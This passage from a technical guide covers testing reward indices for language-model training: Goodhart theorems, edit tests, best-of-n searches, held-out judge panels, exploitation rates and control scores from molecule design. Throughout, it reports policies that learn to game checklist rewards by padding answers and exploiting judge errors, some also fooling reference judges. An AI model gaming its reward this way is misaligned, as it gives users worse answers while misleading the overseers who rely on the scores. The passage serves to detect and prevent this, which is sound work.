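In a small search, the second judge is better because it is nearly always right. Among 10,000 answers, however, it almost certainly grossly overrates at least one, and the winner is then little better than an average answer. A correlation test would probably miss the problem, because a sample of 200 rated answers has an 82% chance of containing no gross errors, and the measured correlation would then be 1.

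Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved when this happens. They write the index as V + X, where V is the target and X the error, and ask what happens to the average of V among answers with an index of at least t as t grows. That average returns to the average of V among all answers, so that the whole gain disappears, if four conditions hold:

- V and X are independent.
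- V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*. For two independent draws of X, the chance that their sum exceeds x, divided by the chance that a single draw does, approaches 2 as x grows. Loosely, a very large sum nearly always comes from one very large draw.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p greater than 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) ÷ P(X > t) approaches 0.

They also proved a more favourable result. The average of V grows without limit if V and the error X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1) ÷ P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows. Normal errors meet the last condition, but exponential errors don't because their ratio is constant.

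El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out several cases in which the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is independent of it. With exponential errors, the target rises to a plateau. With errors that follow a power law, the target rises, then falls back towards its starting average, and the index and the target become negatively correlated among the top scorers. If the target also follows a power law, with a heavier tail than the errors, the index becomes an excellent guide to the target among the top scorers.

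For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/r² − 1) of candidates, as a rough limit. At a correlation (r) of 0.9 that means the top 49%, and at 0.99 the top 14%, or about the best of seven. The limit is better read as a warning than as an exact threshold, since in their own example with two power laws, problems began only when selecting about one candidate in four million.

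Heavy tails also weaken a penalty on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward has a heavy tail under the starting policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy produces an answer with an enormous score t in roughly one case in t and otherwise behaves like the starting policy. If the target has a light tail, its average hardly changes.

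To test whether a real reward model has such tails, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal. Because ordinary sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched directly for high-scoring text. The best string they found scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They found no sign of a dangerously heavy tail, though they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts.

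A checklist score between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents failures caused by heavy tails. But Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation with learned reward models, which Kwa and colleagues think happened because the errors were not independent of the target. Medical models trained on bounded checklists have also got worse.

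### Errors that depend on the target

If the error is independent, selection can waste effort but cannot make the average answer worse than at the start. A better answer always has a better chance of passing a given threshold, so the answers that pass are at least as good on average as the rest. The online essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* therefore studies cases where the whole gain is lost, not cases of unlimited harm. It uses "catastrophic" as in "catastrophic forgetting", where a model that learns a new task loses all its ability at an old one but does not do much worse at it than chance.

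Independence fails when one feature both raises the error and lowers the quality. For example, padding a medical answer earns undeserved points and hides the advice that matters. The index can still mislead when its errors average zero at every level of the target. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the target is standard normal, and the index is exact for targets below −1 or above 1. Between those values, the index has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The index and target have a correlation of 0.52, and none of the errors are heavy-tailed. But under strong selection, nearly every selected case comes from the middle band, so the average target ends up no higher than 1.

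El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the target's average falls without limit as selection gets stronger. The error again averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, but its tail is heaviest where the target is worst, so strong selection picks very bad answers with very large errors. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's version, the target cannot be negative, large errors occur where it is low, and selection drives it to zero. The target falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine the outcome.

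Errors of this kind are likely once a system has used up the improvements that involve no trade-off, as the recommendation system did after using up its spare resource. The online essay *Constructing Goodhart* gives the example of a factory that managers judge by the number of nails it makes. If the factory has been making giant useless nails, smaller moulds let it make more nails of a more useful size, but a well-run factory can only make more nails by making them worse. Existing answers can hide such a trade-off because some are better than others in every respect, so all the components rise together. Comparing answers of similar length, or only those that already score well, reveals the trade-off.

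Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from these theorems in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the favourable case requires the discrepancy between index and target to have a thinner tail than the target. Nobody can write down the target for a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can check that condition or locate the breaking point in advance. They infer that harmful overoptimisation is a plausible default and that developers should limit optimisation on principle.

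Maier and colleagues' argument about the breaking point is sound and applies to every test in this section. Their inference about the default is weaker. As they acknowledge, the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and nobody has shown which family resembles the distribution of a trained model's answers.

### Edit tests

Changing answers on purpose, as suggested earlier for finding omitted items, can also test the finished index. In such an *edit test*, deleting the most important piece of advice should change the score, for example, but rewording the answer without changing its content should not.

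*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a test in which researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. For each edit, they recorded the average change in the reward, on a 100-point scale, under three aggregation rules.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
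| Add a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase row shows how much the score changes when the wording changes but the substance stays the same. Under the weighted sum, adding a needless test or dropping the key advice changed the score by less than paraphrasing did. Naming an item without analysing it raised the score by seven times the paraphrase change. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops the key advice and names one more item gains 6.4 points. This problem was detectable before training, and training did later produce long answers that buried their main advice.

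The other two columns show how a developer can use the test to compare designs. Grouping the criteria removed the reward for naming things, and ProRubric's failure clauses imposed a large penalty for the needless test. But dropping the key advice lowered the score only slightly under every rule, so even the better designs had a fault that a developer might want to fix before training.

Edits can also test a single component. The same researchers tested a criterion on directness and scope that they had added to every checklist in one experiment. The judge marked it unmet for 54% of the untrained model's answers. That share rose to 82% after the researchers added terms from the checklist, but only to 57% after they deleted an answer's key sentence, about the same as for a paraphrase. The criterion detected surplus material fairly well but hardly detected missing advice, which a reader couldn't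 tell from its wording.

Both the content and the position of added text might affect the score. To check this, the researchers put the same kind of material either at the end of an answer or inside it. In 35 medical cases where the two versions were of similar length, the weighted sum rose by 41 points when the material was at the end and by 40 when it was inside. The judge was rewarding the content regardless of its position.

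A high reward for an edit doesn't prove that training will make the model worse. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the weighted sum in all four fields studied, by 23 points in medicine, 19 in writing, 18 in dialogue and 11 in science. Yet the writing model improved after training, while the other three got worse. An edit test measures the incentive the index creates, but the developer still has to judge how training on the index will change the model.

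The test also covers only the edits that somebody thinks of. Its precision is less of a problem. With 300 cases, the interval around the 7.3 points ran from 5.9 to 8.7, so a first test can use fewer cases and still detect an effect of that size.

### Comparing cases that people can rank with certainty

People find it hard to score an outcome, but they can often say immediately which of two outcomes is worse. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used such judgements to check hand-weighted rewards from published research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and examined ten in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing information.

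One check compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer that the car stay parked. Nine of the ten rewards contained enough information to score both trips, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. Those seven add up credit for progress along the road, and the credit for half the journey outweighed the penalty for a collision.

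A reward can rank the two trips correctly and still tolerate far too much risk. Knox and colleagues therefore added a third trip, in which the car arrives safely, and looked for the *indifference point*. This is the probability of success, p, at which the reward rates driving and staying parked equally:

score(parked) = p × score(arrives) + (1 − p) × score(crashes).

If a reward gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −5 for crashing, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of arriving, p, is one third. An optimiser would therefore drive even if almost two trips out of three ended in a crash.

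The researchers converted each indifference point into kilometres driven per collision and compared it with accident figures for American drivers. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where this comparison with real drivers doesn't apply.

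The same arithmetic works for a checklist. The chest-pain checklist at the start fails the simplest comparison, because the long answer, which doesn't mention an ambulance, outscores the short one that does. Raising the ambulance weight from 1.0 to 4.0 corrects the ranking, with the short answer now scoring 0.71 and the long one 0.42. But a model that always writes long answers and mentions the ambulance in half of them would average (1 + 0.42)/2, which is also 0.71. The index therefore gives it the same score as a model that always includes the vital instruction.

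For this checklist, the indifference point is p = 1 − 2/w, where w is the ambulance weight. If doctors would accept at most one omission in 1,000 in exchange for the extra information, w has to be 2,000, while every other weight is below 1. A weight that large is a sign that the ambulance should be a separate requirement with its own tracked failure rate, rather than part of a weighted sum.

Knox and colleagues list eight checks. Besides ranking and indifference points, they treat two findings as definite faults. The first is rewarding behaviour that usually leads to good results instead of rewarding the results themselves, unless the designer has used a method known to be safe. They were confident that 13 of the 19 publications had such rewards, for things like keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These rewards would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable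 pedestrian. Rewarding a medical answer for its citations has the same weakness. The second fault is a loophole that a trained policy has learned to use. To confirm one, they suggest scoring the bad behaviour, then scoring it again with the smallest change that would remove the fault, which amounts to an edit test.

Their remaining checks give only warnings. These checks cover missing attributes, attributes that measure the same thing twice, incomplete task descriptions, and tuning by trial and error.

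A realistic penalty for collisions might stop a car from learning to drive, since a beginner that crashes often would score best by staying parked. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. The final reward should still express the risk that people would accept.

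These checks require almost no resources, but passing them is weak evidence because they cover only the cases someone has chosen. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other framework for validating rewards in autonomous driving. It also judged some of the checks, particularly the search for unintended incentives, impractical to do by hand in such a complex field.

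### Searching for high scores and reading the winners

The last test is meant to find failures that nobody has imagined. The developer takes, say, 50 questions, draws 1,000 answers to each from the starting model and scores them. For each question, experts then rate the first answer drawn and the highest-scoring answer among the first 10, the first 100 and all 1,000, without knowing which is which. The experts read only 200 of the 50,000 answers that the judge has to score.

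If their ratings rise with the index up to 1,000, the index has stayed valid under that much optimisation. If they rise and then fall, the developer has found overoptimisation without training a model. The invented medical model described earlier would show this pattern, because 1% of its answers are padded and a search of 100 answers finds at least one of these 63% of the time.

Searching for the highest-scoring option and examining it can reveal a serious flaw in a measure even when the measure correlates well with the real goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. Their measure of success underestimated this drift, but across randomly chosen settings of the algorithm it had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. They then drew 100,000 settings and picked the one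 that scored highest on the measure. It gave a real satisfaction of 986, when the best setting would have given 56,539.

The experts should also write down which features the winning answers share and ordinary answers lack. The developer can then add those features to ordinary answers and score them again. If the score rises but the quality doesn't, the developer has a new edit test.

Sampling can find only the kinds of answer that the starting model already gives occasionally. If the model gives a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 tries, a search of 1,000 samples has only about a 10% chance of finding one, but training can make that kind of answer common. Passing the test is therefore evidence that the score stays valid under about as much optimisation as the search applied, and a developer who plans to train for longer needs other evidence.

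Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm, training length and situations used for tuning. An index that a developer has revised until it passes a set of edits and questions has the same weakness, so the developer should test the final version on questions that played no part in the revisions.

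| Fault in the index | Correlation | Edit test | Ranking and indifference checks | Best-of-n search with expert readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It leaves out part of the target | Only if existing answers differ in that part | Yes, if someone edits that part | Yes, if a chosen case involves it | Yes, if high-scoring answers sacrifice it |
| The weights are wrong | Rarely | Yes, from the relative size of the changes | Yes | Yes, if existing answers exploit them |
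| A component is only correlated with what it stands for | No | Yes, by raising the component alone | Sometimes | Often |
| The judge makes rare, large errors | Only in very large samples | Only if an edit happens to trigger one | No | Yes, if the search is large enough |
| It rewards bad answers that the starting model almost never gives | No | Yes, if someone thinks of them | Yes, if someone thinks of them | Rarely |

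## Building a held-out check for use during training

Tests before training use answers from the starting model or answers edited by hand. Training can lead a model to give other kinds of answer, so the developer also needs to measure quality during training. A *held-out check* does this by scoring the model's answers at intervals with a measurement that does not affect the reward.

Machine learning researchers ordinarily hold out examples by training on some and testing on the rest. That is enough when every example has a known right answer. With a composite score, the scoring itself may be wrong, and a model that has learned to exploit a judge's mistakes will do so on new questions too. The developer can therefore also keep a separate judge, set of criteria or entire method of measurement out of training and use it only for testing.

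### Degrees of independence

Changing one part of the measurement at a time shows which part is faulty. Each row in the table below compares the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. The percentages are invented.

| Questions | Judge | Criteria | Trained model's answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| From training | Training judge | Training checklists | 93% |
| New | Training judge | Checklists from the same source | 91% |
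| New | Better judge | Checklists from the same source | 74% |
| New | Better judge | Checklists from another source | 55% |
| New | Better judge | None, only an overall preference | 38% |
| New | Doctors | None, only an overall preference | 34% |

Moving to new questions reduces the gain by 2 points, so the model has memorised very little. Replacing the judge removes another 17, which is the part of the gain that came from the training judge's mistakes. The next 19 points come from criteria that one group of checklist writers included and another did not. Dropping the criteria altogether removes another 17, because an overall preference can reflect faults that neither group listed, and extra material need not make up for them. The last 4 points are a difference between doctors and language models.

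Criteria withheld from training help only if they come from a different source than those used in it. If a developer sets aside a random fifth of each checklist, both parts still have the same author, who probably overlooked the same things in each. The physicians' criteria that exposed the weighted sum's failures in medicine were more independent because they came from a different source.

An external benchmark such as HealthBench changes the questions, the judge and the criteria together, so a disagreement with the composite score doesn't show which of the three is responsible. But because the developer made none of them, the benchmark can expose an assumption shared by all the developer's own materials. Human experts are even more independent because they don't share a language model's blind spots, although they too judge the text of an answer and not what happens to the patient.

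### A weak judge, a strong judge and a reference panel

Mahmoud and colleagues used several of these comparisons to follow four training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own checklist, and the reward was a weighted sum over the checklist items. In each field they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

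The check was a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the starting model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors favoured the model. In science it wrongly passed 19.8% of criteria and wrongly failed 4.4%.

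Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 fixed test questions. The training judge and the panel graded the answers with the same checklists, weights and grading instructions, so any difference in score came from the judges. The researchers then asked how many of the criteria the model had just learned to satisfy were genuine gains. Their *exploitation rate* at checkpoint t is

Σ wᵢNᵢJᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢNᵢ,

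where the sums run over every criterion of every test question and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. Nᵢ is 1 if the training judge passes the criterion at this checkpoint but failed it at the previous one, and 0 otherwise. Jᵢ is 1 if all three panel members say the answer does not meet it. If the judge newly passes three criteria with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the whole panel rejects the second, the rate is 0.7/2.0, or 35%.

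| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong judge | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The larger 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies reached higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

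The rate is hard to interpret because it depends on how fast the model is really improving. Suppose the training judge newly passes 200 equally weighted criteria in one interval, 78 of them wrongly, so the rate is 39%. If the correct new passes later fall from 122 to 42 while the wrong ones stay at 78, the rate rises to 65%, although the judge is making no more mistakes than before. A developer should therefore plot the number of wrong passes beside the rate. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on reducing reward hacking, avoids this problem by tracking the share of all criteria that the training judge passes and a stronger judge rejects, whether or not the pass is new.

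Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench as a check with different questions, criteria and grader (GPT-4.1). The HealthBench score of the medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this as losing a quarter of the gain, but these scores give about a fifth. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. HealthBench and panel scores peaked within 100 steps of each other, so the fall under the weak judge is unlikely to be a quirk of the panel.

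The smaller numbers for the strong judge deserve more caution. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 for agreement with medical and science experts, on a measure where 100 is perfect, using about 3,200 expert verdicts per field. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5. By this test the panel is better than the weak judge but no better than the strong one, so some of the strong judge's apparent errors may be the panel's. The experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the test doesn't show how well the panel grades a model that has trained against a judge.

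### The same judges without the checklist

A better judge cannot make up for what a checklist omits. To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the three panel models as judges but removed the checklist. On 500 medical questions, they compared the untrained model's answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% without it.

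The judges without a checklist also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The checklists explain much of this pattern. About 90% of their weight was on items that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was on items that rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of items the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational because they did not rewrite the checklists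 and train again.

A judge without the checklist is still influenced by its instructions. In this comparison, the instructions required judges to rate conciseness before giving an overall rating, and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Judges with other instructions might have penalised length less. The lower rating for factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste, though language models gave that rating too.

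HealthBench would not have revealed this fault. The strong-judge model's HealthBench score rose by about half during training, but when the panel compared answers to HealthBench's questions without using criteria, it preferred the untrained model in 57% of the pairs where it reached a majority. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but about three quarters of the total weight also goes to criteria that reward including something. The benchmark was independent of the training data and the training judge, but it also scores answers with a checklist. A developer who trains on a checklist therefore needs at least one check that scores answers another way.

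The effects of judge errors and omissions added up. In a comparison of all four runs without checklists, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak training judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger judge more than halved the drop in both fields, but even the best of the four trained models won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it was trained from.

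### A signal from the model's own probabilities

Having three leading models grade every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalisation gap*, which needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, the developer puts a question's checklist into the policy's instructions and draws ten answers. The policy then gives the probability of each answer twice, once with the checklist in view and once without it. The gap is the average of

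[log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, checklist)] ÷ length of the answer,

with length measured in tokens, the words and parts of words that the model produces. The average is at most zero in expectation. Apart from its sign, it estimates a KL divergence per token between the model's answers with the checklist and its answers without it.

The signal works because a model can follow a checklist in its instructions. The panel scored the untrained medical model 0.75 with the checklist and 0.25 without it, so the model's answers with the checklist can serve as examples of what training should teach. If the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted, those answers become more probable without the checklist and the gap closes. If it learns to fool the judge instead, the answers it gives without the checklist stop becoming more like those examples.

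Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, the training score was still rising at or near the last checkpoint, so it never indicated when to stop. In a test with three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13 percentage points below the best, while stopping at the training score's peak gave one between 0.45 and 1.81 points below.

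Two other explanations for the closing gap would make the signal meaningless, but the evidence counts against both. The panel's scores for the answers written with the checklist stayed high throughout, which suggests the gap didn't close because those answers were getting worse. Answer length, which could close the gap because longer answers contain more predictable text, also seems an unlikely cause. Answers grew most under the weak judge, and the gap stopped closing in those runs.

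This signal depends entirely on the checklist, so it cannot detect problems the checklist leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without the checklist preferred the untrained model. The signal is useful for detecting when a policy has begun to exploit its judge, but it has to run alongside a check that uses no criteria.

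### Control scores in molecule design

Drug designers built checks of this kind before anyone trained a language model on checklists. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) studied programs that search for molecules likely to act on a chosen protein. The score came from a classifier made of many decision trees, trained on molecules with known activity. A molecule's score was the share of trees that predicted it would be active.

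For each of three proteins, Renz and colleagues split the known molecules into two halves and trained three classifiers. They then searched for molecules that maximised the score from a classifier trained on the first half. A second classifier was trained on the same half with a different random seed, so it differed only in the chance elements of its training. A third was trained on the other half. The scores from the second and third classifiers served as *control scores* and did not influence the search. As the search went on, the optimised score diverged from both control scores, which levelled off at much lower values and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of one classifier and its data, and suggested stopping when the control scores stop rising.

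A gap between the optimised classifier and the second classifier reveals quirks of the optimised classifier, while a gap from the third also reveals quirks of its training data. The third is the more independent check, but it uses half the data, which makes the optimised classifier less accurate.

In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022), Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto objected that the classifiers might have disagreed about high-scoring molecules before any search began. They set aside a tenth of the molecules, added close variants to enlarge the sample, and scored them all with the three classifiers. For the protein EGFR, the molecules that the first classifier scored highest received between 0.5 and 0.6 from it, but below 0.2 from the classifier trained on the other half of the data. A search would therefore have produced a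 large gap between the two scores even if it had not exploited the first classifier.

To allow for this, Langevin and colleagues worked out what control scores to expect. For each molecule the search produced, they randomly drew ten control scores from ordinary molecules with a similar optimised score. These draws gave a range that should contain 95% of control scores if the search had changed only how high the molecules scored. The observed control scores did not fall below this range. When they repeated the searches with classifiers that agreed beforehand, the large gap did not appear, though they also started these searches from different molecules.

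Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise it. If the classifiers' errors are independent, normally distributed and as variable as the true activity, a control score rises only half as much as the optimised score. A gap between the two scores is therefore expected, and even a widening gap can be harmless. The control score never falls in this simple case, so a fall is much stronger evidence of a fault than a gap.

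If the objection is right, the problem lies in the classifier rather than the search, but the score is still unreliable. When equally accurate classifiers disagree about the best molecules, a search that follows one of them will still return molecules that the others score lower, and searching less aggressively would not fix this. Langevin and colleagues also found that some molecules were chemically implausible even when all three classifiers agreed about them, with long chains and bonds that no drug designer would want. The classifiers had learned only to predict activity, not whether a molecule was sensible.

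For a language model, the equivalent precaution is to record, before training, how the check relates to the index. A best-of-n search provides the high-scoring answers needed for this. If answers with an index of 0.8 get an average reference score of 0.6 before training and 0.45 after it, training has changed something besides the index. The method fails once training pushes the index above the highest value the search found, because there are no earlier answers to compare against.

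### Molecules that chemists cannot make

In *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, Gao and Coley (2020) assessed whether chemists could make the proposed molecules, which the optimised scores did not measure. They used a program that plans how to make a molecule by working backwards to ingredients that cost no more than $100 a gram. If the program found a route of at most nine steps within a minute, they counted the molecule as makeable.

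They applied this check to programs that maximise the multi-property scores in GuacaMol. The route-finding program found a route for 68.3% of a random sample from ChEMBL, the database the searches started from, but for only 30.2% of the 100 highest-scoring molecules on the harder tasks. That figure was only slightly higher, at 32.7%, when the searches started from a database where 89.8% of molecules had a route.

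A further comparison suggests that optimisation was the cause. Models that imitated a database without maximising a score produced molecules with routes at about the rate found in the database. Generating new molecules therefore caused little of the loss, most of which appeared when programs maximised a score. A developer can make the same comparison by running the check on both the untrained and the trained model.

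Gao and Coley then multiplied the optimised score by a quick estimate of how hard a molecule is to make, based on how common its fragments are. The share of molecules with a route rose from 30.2% to 80.2%, while the best original score fell, by more than 0.2 on some tasks (on a scale from 0 to 1). The route-planning program was not part of the score, so they could use it to show that the new component worked.

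In *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models*, Guo and Schwaller (2024) included a program that plans synthesis routes in the score. That program then found routes for 77% to 91% of their best molecules, depending on the settings. They argue that designers who care about a property should include it in the objective, which is sound advice for building an index. But the percentage is no longer a test of whether chemists could make the molecules, because the search had maximised it. Guo and Schwaller also stress that a planned route doesn't guarantee that a molecule can be made.

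*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a method that uses several judges together to supply the training reward, which may make the reward more accurate. The developer then needs a judge outside that group for the held-out check. Moving any check into the index may improve the index, but it leaves the developer with one fewer independent measurement.

### How a held-out check fails

A panel of judges looks more reliable than it is if its members make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much information as

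n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies shared their errors about as much as models from one company.

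Adding judges helps little, because the number of independent votes given by the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 people. The nine were worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not have raised this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Requiring a panel of three to reject unanimously, as the exploitation rate does, is therefore less conservative than it appears.

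The most important errors in a reference judge used to check training are the ones it shares with the training judge. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones, against 0.42 between leading models from different companies. A leading model is therefore a fairly independent check on a small open model used as the training judge. A developer who switches to a leading model as the training judge gets a better reward but may lose much of that independence. The developer can measure the loss by having experts label about a hundred answers and comparing the two judges' errors on them.

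If a judge is biased towards some feature of the answers, the gap between the two judges' scores can mislead when training changes that feature. For example, if both judges favour length and the policy triples the length of its answers, both scores rise and the gap stays small. *Rubric Dropout* argues that a fixed bias in either judge can neither create nor hide a gap that widens during training, since it moves the whole curve up or down, but this is true only of a bias that adds the same amount to every answer. Stronger judges are less biased towards such features, but still somewhat biased. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of bias towards padded answers fell from 0.547 for the weakest judge to about 0.13 for a much stronger one.

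A policy can learn to fool a judge that it never trained against. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judge errors in training, describes an experiment in which policies trained with reasoning models as judges produced answers that also fooled the reference judge. They won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used judges unrelated to the training judge to rate answers without a checklist. This was a sensible design, but the paper concluded that a policy could not raise those ratings by gaming its reward. Testing that conclusion requires a check that uses people or facts.

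A different failure occurs when test cases count as new but closely resemble the training data. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* describes how Renz and colleagues built a deliberately useless generator that copied a known molecule and inserted one carbon atom. It got a perfect score for novelty because the benchmark counted any molecule as new if it was not an exact copy. A medical question with only the patient's age changed is new in the same trivial sense. But a model may do worse on test cases far from the training data without having exploited the composite score, because the subject is unfamiliar or the judge is less accurate there. The developer therefore needs some questions from the training source and some from elsewhere.

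Every reference in these studies is also a proxy. Gao and Coley point out that a planned route is neither necessary nor sufficient for making a molecule, since the planning program doesn't cover all of chemistry and depends on a list of ingredients and prices. Before relying on the program, they confirmed that it found routes for most molecules in databases of practical compounds but for only 3.5% of those in a database that lists structures mechanically. Language model judges need the same kind of check, especially on difficult cases. *Checking the Checkers* reports accuracies from 56% to 85% across 18 judges on the harder half of the checklist items that judges disputed, where guessing would score 50%.

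### A minimal check

The following specification covers the faults that the experiments found, for a medical model trained on checklists for about 475 steps.

| Part | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Questions | 300, fixed before training; half from the training source with near-copies removed, half from another source |
| Timing | Once before training, then every 25 steps, with one answer per question and the same generation settings |
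| Judge errors | The training judge and a reference judge from another family grade every answer with the same checklists |
| Omissions | The reference judge sees no checklist and compares each answer with the untrained model's, in both orders |
| Shared bias | Doctors compare a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them, before training and at a late checkpoint |
| Baseline | The reference judge grades high-scoring answers from a best-of-n search on the untrained model |
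| Separation | No score from the check enters the reward |

The doctors' sample should include answers on which the judges agree. Experts who read only disputed cases can settle which judge was right, but they will miss any error that both judges make. The instructions for the comparison without a checklist should not mention a particular quality, such as brevity or thoroughness, because that would reintroduce a criterion. The decision the check has to support determines how many questions it needs and what happens when the developer also uses it to choose a checkpoint.

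The check needs few judge calls compared with training. Twenty checkpoints give 6,000 answers. Grading them all twice with checklists, and comparing those from later checkpoints with the untrained model's in both orders, takes about 23,400 calls. Training at the scale of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, with 16 answers to each of 12,519 questions in each of five passes, requires a judge to grade about a million answers. The check adds a little over 2% to the number of calls, though a reference judge will usually cost more per call.

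The developer should also test the check before relying on it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that adds known biases to a judge and trains a policy against it, so researchers know in advance what a detector should find. For a simpler test that needs no training, the developer can apply the edit tests to the check itself by deleting instructions from answers, padding them or inserting false doses. If the comparison without a checklist doesn't favour the original answers over the edited ones, the check would miss the same faults in a trained model's answers.

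## Checking against outcomes that arrive late

Even the doctors in a held-out check only read what the model wrote. It may take months to learn whether the patient got the right treatment, and the developer may find out for only a few patients. Medical researchers face a similar delay when they test a drug that should prevent deaths over several years. They often use a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement, such as tumour size, that stands in for the outcome. Statisticians, economists and technology companies have developed ways to check early measurements against late outcomes. A developer can use these methods to validate an index, but they become less reliable once someone starts to maximise it.

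### When a surrogate endpoint misleads

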